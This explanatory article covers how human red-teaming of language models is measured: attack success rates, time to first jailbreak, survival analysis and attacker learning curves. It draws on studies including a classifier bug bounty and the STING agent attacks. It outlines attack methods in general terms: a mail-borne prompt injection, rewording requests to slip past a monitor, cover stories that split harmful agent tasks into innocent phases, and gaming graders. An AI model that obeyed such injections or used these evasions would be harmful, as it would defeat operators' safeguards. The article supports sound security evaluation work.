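# Human red-teaming and attacker learning curves: how long people take to find an attack and use it again

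## What human red-teaming is and why time is measured

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Companies hire people to break into their own computer networks, and AI developers do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attackers, called the red team, talk to the model or feed it documents and try to make it do something its developer never wants it to do. In human red-teaming, people devise the attacks themselves instead of having another program write them, as in automated red-teaming.

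Red-teamers have varied backgrounds. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI, distinguishes skilled professionals from members of the public who attack under controlled or competitive conditions. Some of the working red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) belong to outside firms that test other companies' systems under contract. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that they varied widely in almost every respect. The expertise required ranged from none to a professional licence, and the access provided ranged from an ordinary chat window to a programming interface for a deployed agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending mail). Attackers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Organisers often also set rules of engagement, which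 state what the attackers must not do.

At the end, the red team gives the owner a record of its attacks and its judgement of which ones worked, either in free form or on a fixed template. The owner can then choose what to repair. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to exercises that amount to collecting clever attacks, arguing that the owner gains most from a broad awareness, before release, of how the product could fail. That is a fair objection to judging a red team by speed alone, but speed is still one of the few results that an owner can compare across exercises.

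### Attacks and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model comply with a request that its developer or operator meant it to refuse. Suppose a supermarket's recipe assistant declines every question that isn't about food. If a customer finds a way of asking that gets it to write a poem about football, the customer has found a jailbreak. The jailbreak is universal if the same approach also gets the assistant to discuss tax, chess and most other forbidden subjects. Testers set different thresholds for "universal", but in every case an attacker who has a universal jailbreak needs almost no extra effort for the next forbidden request.

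Prompt injection is text that makes a language model disregard its deployer's instructions. The text is often in material that the model reads as part of its task. For example, if an office assistant model summarises incoming mail, one message might contain an instruction to end the summary with the word "pineapple". If the model does so, the injection has worked, even though the person using the assistant typed nothing unusual.

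The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as standard across the literature. Every such rate depends on a human or automated judge to decide whether each answer counts as a success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, like comparing the share of patients alive after three years on one treatment with the share alive after two years on another. Published jailbreak studies often compare unlike quantities. For example, one rate may count single attempts, while another allows many attempts at each request and scores only the best. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries on average, and each try is independent.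 Against the same system, an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one try, 63% with a hundred and over 99% with five hundred.

Persistent attackers usually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. A more recent result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) qualifies this slightly. FAR.AI ran an automated attack toolkit against four leading models and worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with it. The figure was $58 for Grok 4.5. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI does not call those two models secure, because it held some attacks back and expects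 a skilled person to find more than the toolkit does.

Measuring how much effort it takes to break a system therefore distinguishes systems much better than asking whether they break, since the answer to that is nearly always "yes" or "not yet". The difference between $58 and $14,000, for example, is a factor of more than 200.

### Security as effort

Makers of safes face the same difficulty, since any safe will open if the burglar has long enough, so they test safes against a time limit. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test for the TL-15 rating. Two skilled testers, who have the manufacturer's drawings, attack the safe for fifteen minutes, counting only the time when a tool is in use. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The standard (UL, 2009) also covers harder classes, including TXTL-60X6, which requires the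 body as well as the door to withstand tools, torches and explosives.

The US military rates security cabinets in person-time, the number of people multiplied by the time they work. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet resists 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes of covert entry and 10 man-minutes of forced entry. The longest rating is 120 times the shortest only because each rating defines a successful entry differently. A paper in the archive of Packet Storm, a computer-security site, proposed similar ratings for computer products, with time and tools as the two main factors.

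Such a rating is harder to define for a computer. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) made the first serious attempt to do so using reliability theory. The official security levels of the time, set out in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards that designers had built into a system, but a higher grade did not show that the system would resist attack better. Reliability engineers had a more useful measure, the probability that a machine will run for a given time without failing, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted an equivalent for security.

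They replaced clock time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, and its clean record would not show that it is secure. Effort here includes the attacker's money, hours, experience and ability, as well as work that the system's owner never sees, such as practice on a different system.

The mathematics carries over directly. Let *E* be the effort that an attacker needs for the next breach. The security function is

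*R(e) = P(E > e)*,

the probability that the system still holds after the attacker has spent effort *e*. If *f(e)* is the probability density of *E*, then the hazard is

*h(e) = f(e) / R(e)*,

the rate of success at effort *e* among attacks that have not yet succeeded. *E* covers only the first breach through a particular weakness. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some weaknesses, once an attacker has found them, allow many more breaches with little effort, so that breaches come in clusters. The gap between discovering an attack and reusing it was there in the theory from the start.

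The hazard falls if an attacker tries her most promising ideas first, and rises if she learns from each failure. Littlewood and colleagues guessed that both effects might be present and roughly cancel out, leaving the hazard constant, but they said this needed to be tested by experiment. They also did not know whether *R(e)* falls to zero, which would mean that unlimited effort is sure to succeed. And they doubted that a hundred people spending an hour each are equivalent to one person spending a hundred hours, since attackers may all draw on the same few ideas.

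They proposed letting "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording what happened. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment of this kind.

### An early campaign that counted attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large human red-teaming campaigns against language models, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. Afterward they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The campaign produced 38,961 attacks.

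The assistant ran on one of four types of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had.

| Type of model | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None beyond one sample conversation that sets the format | The baseline |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | Little different from the plain model |
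| Rejection sampling | The model drafts sixteen answers, and a second model, trained to score harmlessness, passes on the best two | The hardest type to attack overall, partly because its answers tended to be evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training that rewards answers to which the scoring model gives high marks | Harder to attack as size increased, by the scoring model's marks; no clear trend in the workers' own ratings |

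This is a good design for comparing types of model, and its random assignment is an advantage over many later exercises. It is much weaker as a record of how attackers work.

People disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts again, and agreement across all the raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49. If raters cannot agree whether an attack succeeded, they have no agreed end point for measuring how long it took.

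The number of attacks is also a poor measure of effort. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were clearly better at it than others, though the main results held when Ganguli and colleagues corrected for both. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded volume, and some of them repeatedly reused a fill-in-the-blank template with new words. Each reuse counts as much as the original idea. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found kinds of successful attack that are missing from the released data, even though it contains tens of thousands of attempts.

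The paper mentions working speed when discussing fair pay, stating that a worker could finish at least two batches of five conversations an hour, or one conversation every six minutes or less. Its main results are averages by model type and size, so they don't show how long a newcomer needed for a first success or whether the fiftieth conversation went better than the fifth. Government testers have since begun measuring effort in hours, and the UK AI Security Institute now reports how much expert time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak.

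### Three questions behind one number

Time is easier to interpret than a count, but it is still ambiguous. Suppose a tester breaks one chatbot in four hours on Monday and another in one hour on Thursday. The second chatbot may be weaker, or the tester may have learned something on Monday that helped on Thursday. If a colleague did Thursday's work, the colleague may just be better at it. Each explanation concerns a different quantity, so an organiser has to plan how to measure the one that matters before the exercise begins.

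To compare how hard two systems are to attack, the organiser needs comparable attackers on each. These can be the same people or, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, people assigned at random. The definition of success also has to stay the same, because changing it can change the result, as it did for the filing cabinet with three ratings.

Comparing attackers' skill requires different attackers to face the same system from the same starting point. Hours are a crude measure for this comparison. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats the attacker's education, skill and experience as parts of effort. On that view, the hours recorded for an expert leave out years of earlier work.

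Learning is the hardest of the three to measure. It shows only when the same attacker attempts several tasks in sequence, and the tasks must be equally hard or be given to different people in different orders, because otherwise an easy task at the end will look like progress. Even then, a tester who reuses an earlier jailbreak on a different chatbot may finish in minutes without having become any better at finding new ones.

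## How the time to a first successful attack is measured

The organiser has to define success before timing an attack, and the definition can change the measured time from minutes to days. An attacker who needs only one bad answer from a chatbot may finish within a few hours, while one who needs a universal jailbreak may still be working on the same chatbot a week later.

### What counts as a success

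In some exercises, nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. A capture-the-flag contest hides a secret string, the flag, in each target, and a player succeeds by submitting the right string. Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game, counts an attack as successful only if the model's reply matches a fixed phrase. Such rules leave no room for dispute, but they work only if a string can stand for the harm. Someone or something has to read a chatbot's answers to find out whether it gives dangerous advice.

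Attackers can judge for themselves whether an attack succeeded. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave twenty students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities 45 minutes to make chatbots repeat the prejudices that such graduates face. The participants rated their own 82 attempts, calling 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if ambiguous results count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. The rule for ambiguous results can change the time to first success much more. If an attacker gets an ambiguous result after five minutes and a clear success after thirty, the rule changes her time by a factor of six.

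In larger exercises, the judge is usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion, which is what an ideal expert would decide, from the judge used in the expert's place. They also point out that a criterion can be precise but worthless, such as one that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a success.

First-success times are unusually sensitive to a lenient judge. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers adds at most one percentage point to an attack success rate. But an attacker who keeps trying and never really succeeds has an even chance of being credited with a false success by the 69th attempt, because every attempt can be misjudged and the first wrong pass is recorded as the first success. Having a person check every claimed first success is a remedy that takes little work, since there is at most one per attacker.

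When an attack rewrites a request, the judge also needs to assess the answer against the original. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests in which a program rewrote harmful requests to get them past a monitor. A rewritten request might pass simply because the rewriting had made it harmless. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the monitor did not flag the exchange and a second model judged the answer harmful as a reply to the original request.

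Universal jailbreaks also need a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) require one to reliably draw detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They tested classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, by inviting outsiders to attack a guarded version of Claude. An attacker had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program compared each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as much.

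No report passed on all ten questions, so by this rule nobody succeeded. Nine reports passed on at least seven, so a threshold of seven would have given Sharma and colleagues nine successes to time. When they required the full detail of the unguarded model instead of half, no report passed on more than five questions.

Many of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Their writers had reworded questions so vaguely that the answers were no longer much use for the harmful purpose, or had asked for very long answers that touched on many of the points in the marking scheme. Another report looked like a real universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error, which let a little more text through after the output classifier had already flagged it. Not counting it as a defeat of the classifiers is right if the aim is to measure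 the classifiers, as they did. But an attacker doesn't care which part of the system failed, so the time to a first successful attack on the whole system should arguably be measured up to that report.

Other testers define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, uses eight questions and keeps the half-score rule. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost figures, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five risk domains. A jailbreak that works on every explosives question and on nothing else is universal by that rule. Because the definitions differ, it makes little sense to rank these sources' times to a "universal jailbreak" on one scale.

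Evaluators don't have to set a threshold for success in advance. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose drawing a curve for each red-teamer that plots harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Readers can then pick any threshold and see when the attacker reached it. This method requires more grading, because every request needs a score rather than a yes or no.

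### Choosing a clock

Calendar time is the easiest to measure. It runs from the opening of the event to each attacker's first success, so it includes sleep and hours spent at other jobs. The Crucible platform for AI-hacking challenges measures time this way. Timing from an attacker's own first attempt excludes the delay before they start, but still includes overnight breaks. Active time excludes breaks too, much as people who test safes count only the minutes when a tool is in use.

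For a team, the organiser can add up the members' active time in person-hours, as the US military does for its cabinets. Instead of measuring time, the organiser can count attempts or add up their cost.

The best measure of time depends on the question. Calendar time matters to a company that hopes to repair a flaw before outsiders find it, because the repair takes calendar time too. Person-hours matter to an organiser, who pays for them. Active time probably comes closest to measuring how hard the system is to break, but it is also the hardest to record.

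Sharma and colleagues had to reconstruct how long each participant was active from the log of queries, the only objective record, because participants worked from home over weeks. They divided the log into intervals of equal length and added up the intervals in which a person made at least one query. Intervals that are too short miss the time an attacker spends thinking between queries, while intervals that are too long include breaks, so they chose the length that best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey.

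The estimate for the whole programme was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Even with complete logs, the upper bound is more than twice the lower. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may also overstate their hours, which would inflate the estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies more directly on self-reports, since participants state how long each jailbreak took to develop when they submit it.

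The starting time needs to be defined with the same care. An attacker may have read the rules the day before or practised on a similar chatbot, and most measurements leave out this preparation. Exact time stamps don't always make the starting time certain. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) measured how long security flaws stayed unrepaired in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every change to the kernel's code carries a date, but the researchers needed a tool to work out which change had introduced each flaw, so they treat their starting times as approximate.

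The end time is also uncertain if people report their own successes. A bounty hunter who finds a jailbreak on Tuesday may refine it until Friday before submitting it. Researchers who use submission dates instead of conversation logs would then record the success three days late.

Some safeguards slow attackers down without stopping them. If a company bans accounts that look suspicious, for example, attackers have to spend time getting new ones. Banning real testers would waste their paid hours, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their results. The size of the penalty is set by how long a second group of testers, working separately, takes to get around a ban.

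### One competition on two clocks

A ten-day contest in September 2025 shows how much the choice of starting point affects the measured time. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, a security-training platform, set eleven capture-the-flag challenges against AI systems. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) uses the contest logs to measure the time to their first solve from two starting points.

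| Hours to first solve | Under 1 | 1–2 | 2–6 | 6–12 | 12–24 | Over 24 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the event | 40 | 11 | 37 | 18 | 43 | 68 | 13.6 |
| From the team's own first launch of a challenge | 158 | 15 | 21 | 5 | 7 | 11 | about 0.32 |

The two rows describe the same 217 first solves. The typical team needs more than half a day on the first clock and 19 minutes on the second. This roughly fortyfold difference comes from when teams chose to begin. Bozdemir and colleagues make the same point and use the second clock as their standard. Most of the 68 teams that took over a day on the first clock had started late rather than struggled.

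The second clock is better, but it keeps running after the first launch even when nobody is working. A team that opened a challenge at midnight, went to bed and solved it at nine is recorded as taking nine hours. The eleven teams that took more than a day surely did not work the whole time. The study also switches between players and teams, and a team's 19 minutes could be the work of one person or several.

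The 19 minutes are the time a team took to first solve any challenge, which is a modest achievement. The introductory challenge was meant to be easy, and 213 of the 217 teams solved it. Only 74 teams solved the final challenge, which required combining several steps.

The most serious problem is that Bozdemir and colleagues call a participant "active" only if they solved at least one challenge, so both medians cover only people who succeeded. The medians exclude the other 287 registrants, whether they never logged in or tried for a week and failed.

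On the launch clock, 158 teams had a solve within an hour. If just 100 of the 287 missing registrants had worked on a challenge for over an hour without solving anything, the true median among all who tried would be above one hour instead of 19 minutes. Perhaps far fewer did so, since many people sign up for contests and never appear. Counting everyone who launched a challenge, rather than only those who solved one, could have distinguished registrants who tried and failed from those who never started.

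Sharma and colleagues defined activity by effort instead. Of the 405 people they invited, they counted as active the 183 who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. This rule still counts attackers who never succeeded. It would wrongly exclude someone who broke the system at once without being blocked, but nobody in this programme did that.

### How to count attackers who never succeed

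If an attacker works for eight hours without success, the organiser knows only that a successful attack would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out censored attempts makes a system look weaker than it is, because only the quicker attackers remain. Recording eight hours as if the attacker had succeeded then is less misleading, but still understates the time needed.

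Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. The method can be used to study the time until any event. In the Linux study, the event is a repair, and a flaw "survives" until someone fixes it.

Let *T* be the time an attacker needs for a first success. The survival curve is

*S(t) = P(T > t)*,

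the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded at time *t*. This is the security function of Littlewood and colleagues with time in place of effort. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The median time is the point where it reaches one half. If time comes in separate steps, such as attempts, the hazard at step *k* is

*h(k) = P(T = k, given that T ≥ k)*,

the chance of succeeding at that step for someone who has failed at every earlier one. To survive three steps an attacker has to fail at the first, then the second, then the third, so *S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3))*.

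In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate the curve from data with censored observations, and it uses exactly this product. At each moment when somebody succeeds, let *n* be the number of people who were still trying just before and *d* the number who succeed. The estimated chance of getting through that moment without a success is *1 − d/n*. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies these together:

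*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)*,

with one factor for every success time up to *t*. People who stop without success count in *n* for as long as they keep trying and disappear from it afterward. Their hours are not wasted, and nobody has to guess when they would have succeeded.

### A worked example

Suppose ten people each have up to eight hours to attack a chatbot. Five succeed, after 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours. Two give up, after 2.5 and 4 hours. The other three run out of time.

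| Hours | What happens | Still trying just before | Factor | Estimated share without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One succeeds | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | One succeeds | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 2 | One succeeds | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | One gives up | 7 | none | 0.70 |
| 3 | One succeeds | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 4 | One gives up | 5 | none | 0.58 |
| 5 | One succeeds | 4 | 3/4 | 0.44 |
| 8 | Three run out of time | 3 | none | 0.44 |

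The median time among the five who succeeded is 2 hours. The median for all ten is 5 hours, which is when the Kaplan-Meier curve first drops to one half or below. An organiser who gave the owner only the first figure would understate the median time to a first successful attack by more than half.

The average is harder to get. Nobody knows how long the last three would have taken, and if one of them would never have succeeded, there is no finite average at all. The restricted mean avoids this by stopping at a limit *L*. It is the average time without a success during the first *L* hours, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to that point:

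*M(L) = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = L*.

For the ten attackers and a limit of eight hours the curve is a staircase, so the area is a sum of rectangles:

*(1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) + (0.583 × 2) + (0.4375 × 3) ≈ 4.9 hours*.

Unlike the median, which uses a single point on the curve, the restricted mean uses the whole curve and exists even if most attackers fail. However, it depends on the limit, *L*. The same ten people have a restricted mean of about 3.0 hours if the limit is four hours, so restricted means are comparable only if they use the same *L*.

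Ten people is also a very small sample. Greenwood's formula, from 1926, estimates how far a Kaplan-Meier curve might be off by chance. In this example, the share of attackers without a success after eight hours is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 73%. That evidence would not be enough to call a second chatbot safer if its figure were 60%.

In the first two hours, the ten attackers worked a combined 17.5 hours and had three successes, a hazard of about 0.17 per hour. After that, they worked another 24.5 hours and had two, or about 0.08 per hour. The hazard fell by about half, perhaps because the attackers had used up their best ideas. But a pooled hazard also falls if the attackers differ in skill, because the best ones succeed early and those still trying are mostly less skilled.

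Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, the other half has a 1% chance, and these chances never change. The pooled hazard is about 25% at the first attempt. After ten failures, nearly everyone left belongs to the weaker half, so the hazard is about 1%.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured time in number of attempts for automated attacks that try many variations of each forbidden request. The survival curve for all requests pooled together fell more and more slowly, while the curve for the single hardest request fell at a steady exponential rate. In a finite collection, the pooled curve eventually matches the hardest request's curve, because only that request is left. The shape of a pooled curve alone therefore can't show whether individual attackers are learning or running out of ideas.

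### If nobody succeeds

If no attack succeeds, the survival curve stays at 1 throughout and the median time to a first success is unknown. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 is this kind of result, a lower limit on a cost that could be far higher.

If the hazard is constant at *r* successes per hour, the chance of seeing none in *H* hours is *e*^(*−rH*), which falls to 5% when *rH* is about 3. At the 95% confidence level, a programme like that of Sharma and colleagues, with 4,720 hours and no universal jailbreak, would therefore rule out any rate above about one success per 1,570 hours. With 3,242 hours, the lower end of their estimate, the limit is about one per 1,080 hours.

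Pooling hours across participants treats every hour as interchangeable, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted. Divided among 183 active participants, 4,720 hours is about 26 hours each, so the total is little evidence of what one determined expert could do in 1,000 hours alone.

### If people give up because they are doing badly

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that people who stop at a given moment have the same prospects as those who carry on. A time limit that applies to everybody satisfies this assumption because it cuts off good and bad attackers alike. In the exercise by Kim and colleagues, one participant asked to stop ten minutes early, and the other nineteen stopped because the 45 minutes were over. Fourteen of the twenty said they would have liked longer.

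Giving up is different because people usually do it when they are getting nowhere. When that happens, the attackers who remain are better than average, but the method assumes the quitters would have succeeded at the same rate. The curve then falls too fast, and the system looks weaker than it is. If strong attackers leave early instead, perhaps for a better-paid contest, the system looks stronger than it is.

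In the competition data, 124 of the 217 active teams solved at least ten of the eleven challenges, and all 124 attempted the final one. Of the other 93 teams, 46 attempted it and only one solved it. The solve rate for the final challenge was 44% among teams that attempted it and 34% among all active teams. The second figure is probably closer to what the rate would have been if every team had tried, because the 47 teams that did not try were all from the group that solved fewer challenges.

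An analyst cannot detect the problem from the times alone, because the data would look the same whether the people who quit had no chance or were five minutes from success. The analyst can, however, work out how much it could change the results. In the example of the ten attackers, if neither of the two who gave up would have succeeded within eight hours, half of the group remains without a success at the end, and the restricted mean rises from 4.9 to about 5.2 hours. If both would have succeeded the moment after they left, the median drops to 3 hours, the share without success to 30% and the restricted mean to 4.2 hours.

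The range from 4.2 to 5.2 hours is narrow enough for most purposes because only two of the ten people gave up. If five had given up, the range would be too wide to be much use. Asking people why they stopped, and paying them for their time rather than only for success, helps more than any correction afterward.

### Counting strategies instead of hours

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to automated attacks, but counts strategies tried instead of hours. Its system, STING, tests whether agents can be led step by step into doing illegal or harmful tasks. One language model, the strategist, invents a cover story and splits the task into phases that look innocent. A second model plays the user and takes the agent through the phases in conversation, while two more check whether the agent has refused and whether each phase is complete. An attack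 succeeds when the agent has completed every phase.

Talokar and colleagues took 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a public collection, and worded each in four ways, making 176 tasks in all. STING tried up to ten strategies on each task, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stopped at the first success. If all ten strategies failed, the task counted as censored at ten strategies.

They prefer to draw the survival curve upside down. The discovery function

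*Dis(s) = P(S ≤ s) = 1 − Sur(s)*

is the share of tasks for which at least one of the first *s* strategies has succeeded, where *S* is the number of the first successful strategy and *Sur(s)* is the survival curve. The steeper its climb, the sooner the agent gives way. They estimate it with the Kaplan-Meier method, although here the method has little to do. A program doesn't lose heart after the fourth strategy, so every task runs until success or until the limit, and the estimate is just the plain share of tasks broken so far.

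To sum up the curve in one number they add its values, and they call the result the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD:

*RMJD(10) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)*.

A task adds 10 to the total before averaging if the attack succeeds with the first strategy, 9 if it first succeeds with the second, 1 if it first succeeds with the tenth, and 0 if it never succeeds. A higher RMJD therefore means a weaker system, the reverse of the restricted mean time. Suppose two agents each fail on half of the tasks, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth. Their attack success rates are the same, but their RMJDs are 5 and 0.5.

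Talokar and colleagues compared five models this way. Attacks succeeded soonest and most often against Qwen3-Next, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same at every limit they set on the number of strategies.

They also used hazards to compare languages. A Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics, assumes that a factor such as language multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, called the hazard ratio. They compared only attacks on the same task, so that differences in task difficulty would not be mistaken for differences between languages. For Qwen3-Next, the ratio for Telugu against English was between 0.44 and 0.74, meaning that attacks succeeded more slowly in Telugu. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio for Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08, meaning that attacks succeeded faster in Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference for any language.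 A Cox model would also suit human red-teaming, with the attacker's experience in place of language, if enough attackers take part.

Talokar and colleagues do not compare STING's success rate with that of X-Teaming, an earlier system, because the two define a jailbreak differently. They also scored each conversation by how much of the harmful task the agent had carried out with its tools. When they told the attacking program which tools the agent could use, GPT-5.1's score rose from 31 to 37 out of 100, but the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 39%. Both changes are within the margin of error. The two measures differed partly because some agents satisfied a phase from their own knowledge without using a tool, which counted as success but added little to the score.

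Counting strategies rather than time excludes the effects of overnight breaks, slow connections and differences in hardware, and another laboratory can repeat the count exactly. But the count doesn't reflect how much work each strategy takes. A strategy that succeeds in two turns counts the same as one that fails after ten. One agent could therefore take several times as many messages to break as another with the same RMJD. Talokar and colleagues limit both turns and strategies, but only strategies enter the RMJD.

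The order of the strategies also means less than the order of a person's attempts. STING asks its strategist for ten different plans at once, so the failure of the first six can't influence the seventh, although the attacking model does adapt within each conversation. A person's seventh idea usually comes from thinking about the earlier ones, which may take an afternoon but would add only one step to a count of strategies.

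Strategies also vary in how much effort they represent, even when a machine supplies them. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacking and checking models with weaker ones, the average task score hardly changed. When they also replaced the strategist model with a weaker one, the score fell from about 70 to 59 out of 100, although the limit was still five strategies per task.

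## Whether attackers improve with practice

Measuring whether attackers learn requires tracking the same person across a series of new tasks, and few records of attacks do this. Most of the evidence about attackers instead shows one of two other curves that people also call learning curves, and both can rise steadily even if nobody improves.

### Three curves with the same name

A plot of the share of attackers who have succeeded by time *t*, which is one minus the survival curve, can look like a textbook learning curve even when no attacker improves. Suppose every attacker has a constant hazard of 0.5 successes per hour. Then 39% have succeeded after one hour, 63% after two and 78% after three. The curve climbs quickly and then levels off, but anyone still trying at the start of the third hour is as likely to succeed in that hour as they were in the first.

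Another curve plots all attackers' cumulative successes against time or attempts. One prolific attacker can contribute hundreds of these successes. The total never falls, so only its slope is informative. The slope gets steeper if the attackers improve, but also if they move to an easier target, stronger attackers join, or somebody finds an attack that works in many places and keeps submitting it.

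Individual learning shows only in how long one attacker takes on successive fresh tasks. If *T(n)* is the time she needs for the *n*th task, learning makes *T(n)* fall as *n* grows. The tasks must be fresh, meaning that she hasn't solved them before and can't solve them by pasting in an attack she already has, because otherwise *T(n)* measures reuse.

The same records can produce all three curves. Suppose Ann breaks five equally hard chatbots in 60, 50, 40, 35 and 30 minutes, while Ben breaks the first one in 20 minutes and stops. The share of attackers who have succeeded reaches one half after 20 minutes and 100% after an hour, where it stays, so Ann's improvement doesn't appear in it. The pooled count of successes reaches six after 215 minutes and mixes Ben's success with hers. Ann's five times show that she halved her time. Ben has only one time, so we can't tell whether he was learning.

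### The law of practice

Psychologists have timed people practising simple tasks since the 1920s. Improvement is usually fast at first and slow later. For decades the standard description was the power law of practice,

*T(n) = T(1) × n*^(*−b*),

where *b* is the learning rate. If an attacker needs 60 minutes for the first task and *b* is 0.3, the tenth task takes about 30 minutes and the hundredth about 15. Each tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Going from one task to two saves 11 minutes, while going from 20 tasks to 40 saves less than five.

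The main rival is an exponential law,

*T(n) = T(1) × e*^(*−c(n−1)*),

in which every task cuts the time by the same percentage. With *c* at 0.077, the cut is about 7% per task, and the tenth task again takes 30 minutes. The two laws agree on the first task and the tenth, and then they separate:

| Task number | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, minutes | 60 | 49 | 37 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
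| Exponential law, minutes | 60 | 56 | 44 | 30 | 14 | 3 |

Researchers often add a minimum time to such formulas because even an expert needs time to type, and this would make the exponential curve level off well above three minutes. The choice of law still matters for forecasting what a trained red team could do, because the power law predicts little progress after the tenth task, while the exponential law predicts a lot.

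In 2000 the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found that individual people's learning was closer to an exponential curve, and argued that the power law was largely a product of averaging. For example, if two attackers both start at 60 minutes, and one halves her time with each task while the other cuts his by a tenth, their average times are 60, 42, 32, 26 and 22 minutes. The average drops by 30% after the first task but by only 16% after the fourth. The group's rate of improvement seems to slow, as a power law predicts, although each attacker improves at a constant rate.

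In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues accept that averaging produced the power law. They also point out that both the power law and the exponential law assume that progress slows steadily, which isn't always true. A delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and only later follow an exponential curve, best described learning in a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined.

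This research is about response times in tasks where people already know roughly what to do. The time it takes to find an attack depends far more on luck. Suppose an attacker's average time falls from 60 minutes on the first task to 30 on the tenth, and her times follow an exponential distribution with those averages, which means many short times and a few very long ones. There is still a one in three chance that she takes longer on the tenth task than on the first. An organiser who compared only those two tasks would need more than 50 attackers for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With only one attacker's record of ten tasks, an organiser usually can't tell whether she improved, let alone which law her improvement followed.

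### How group curves mislead

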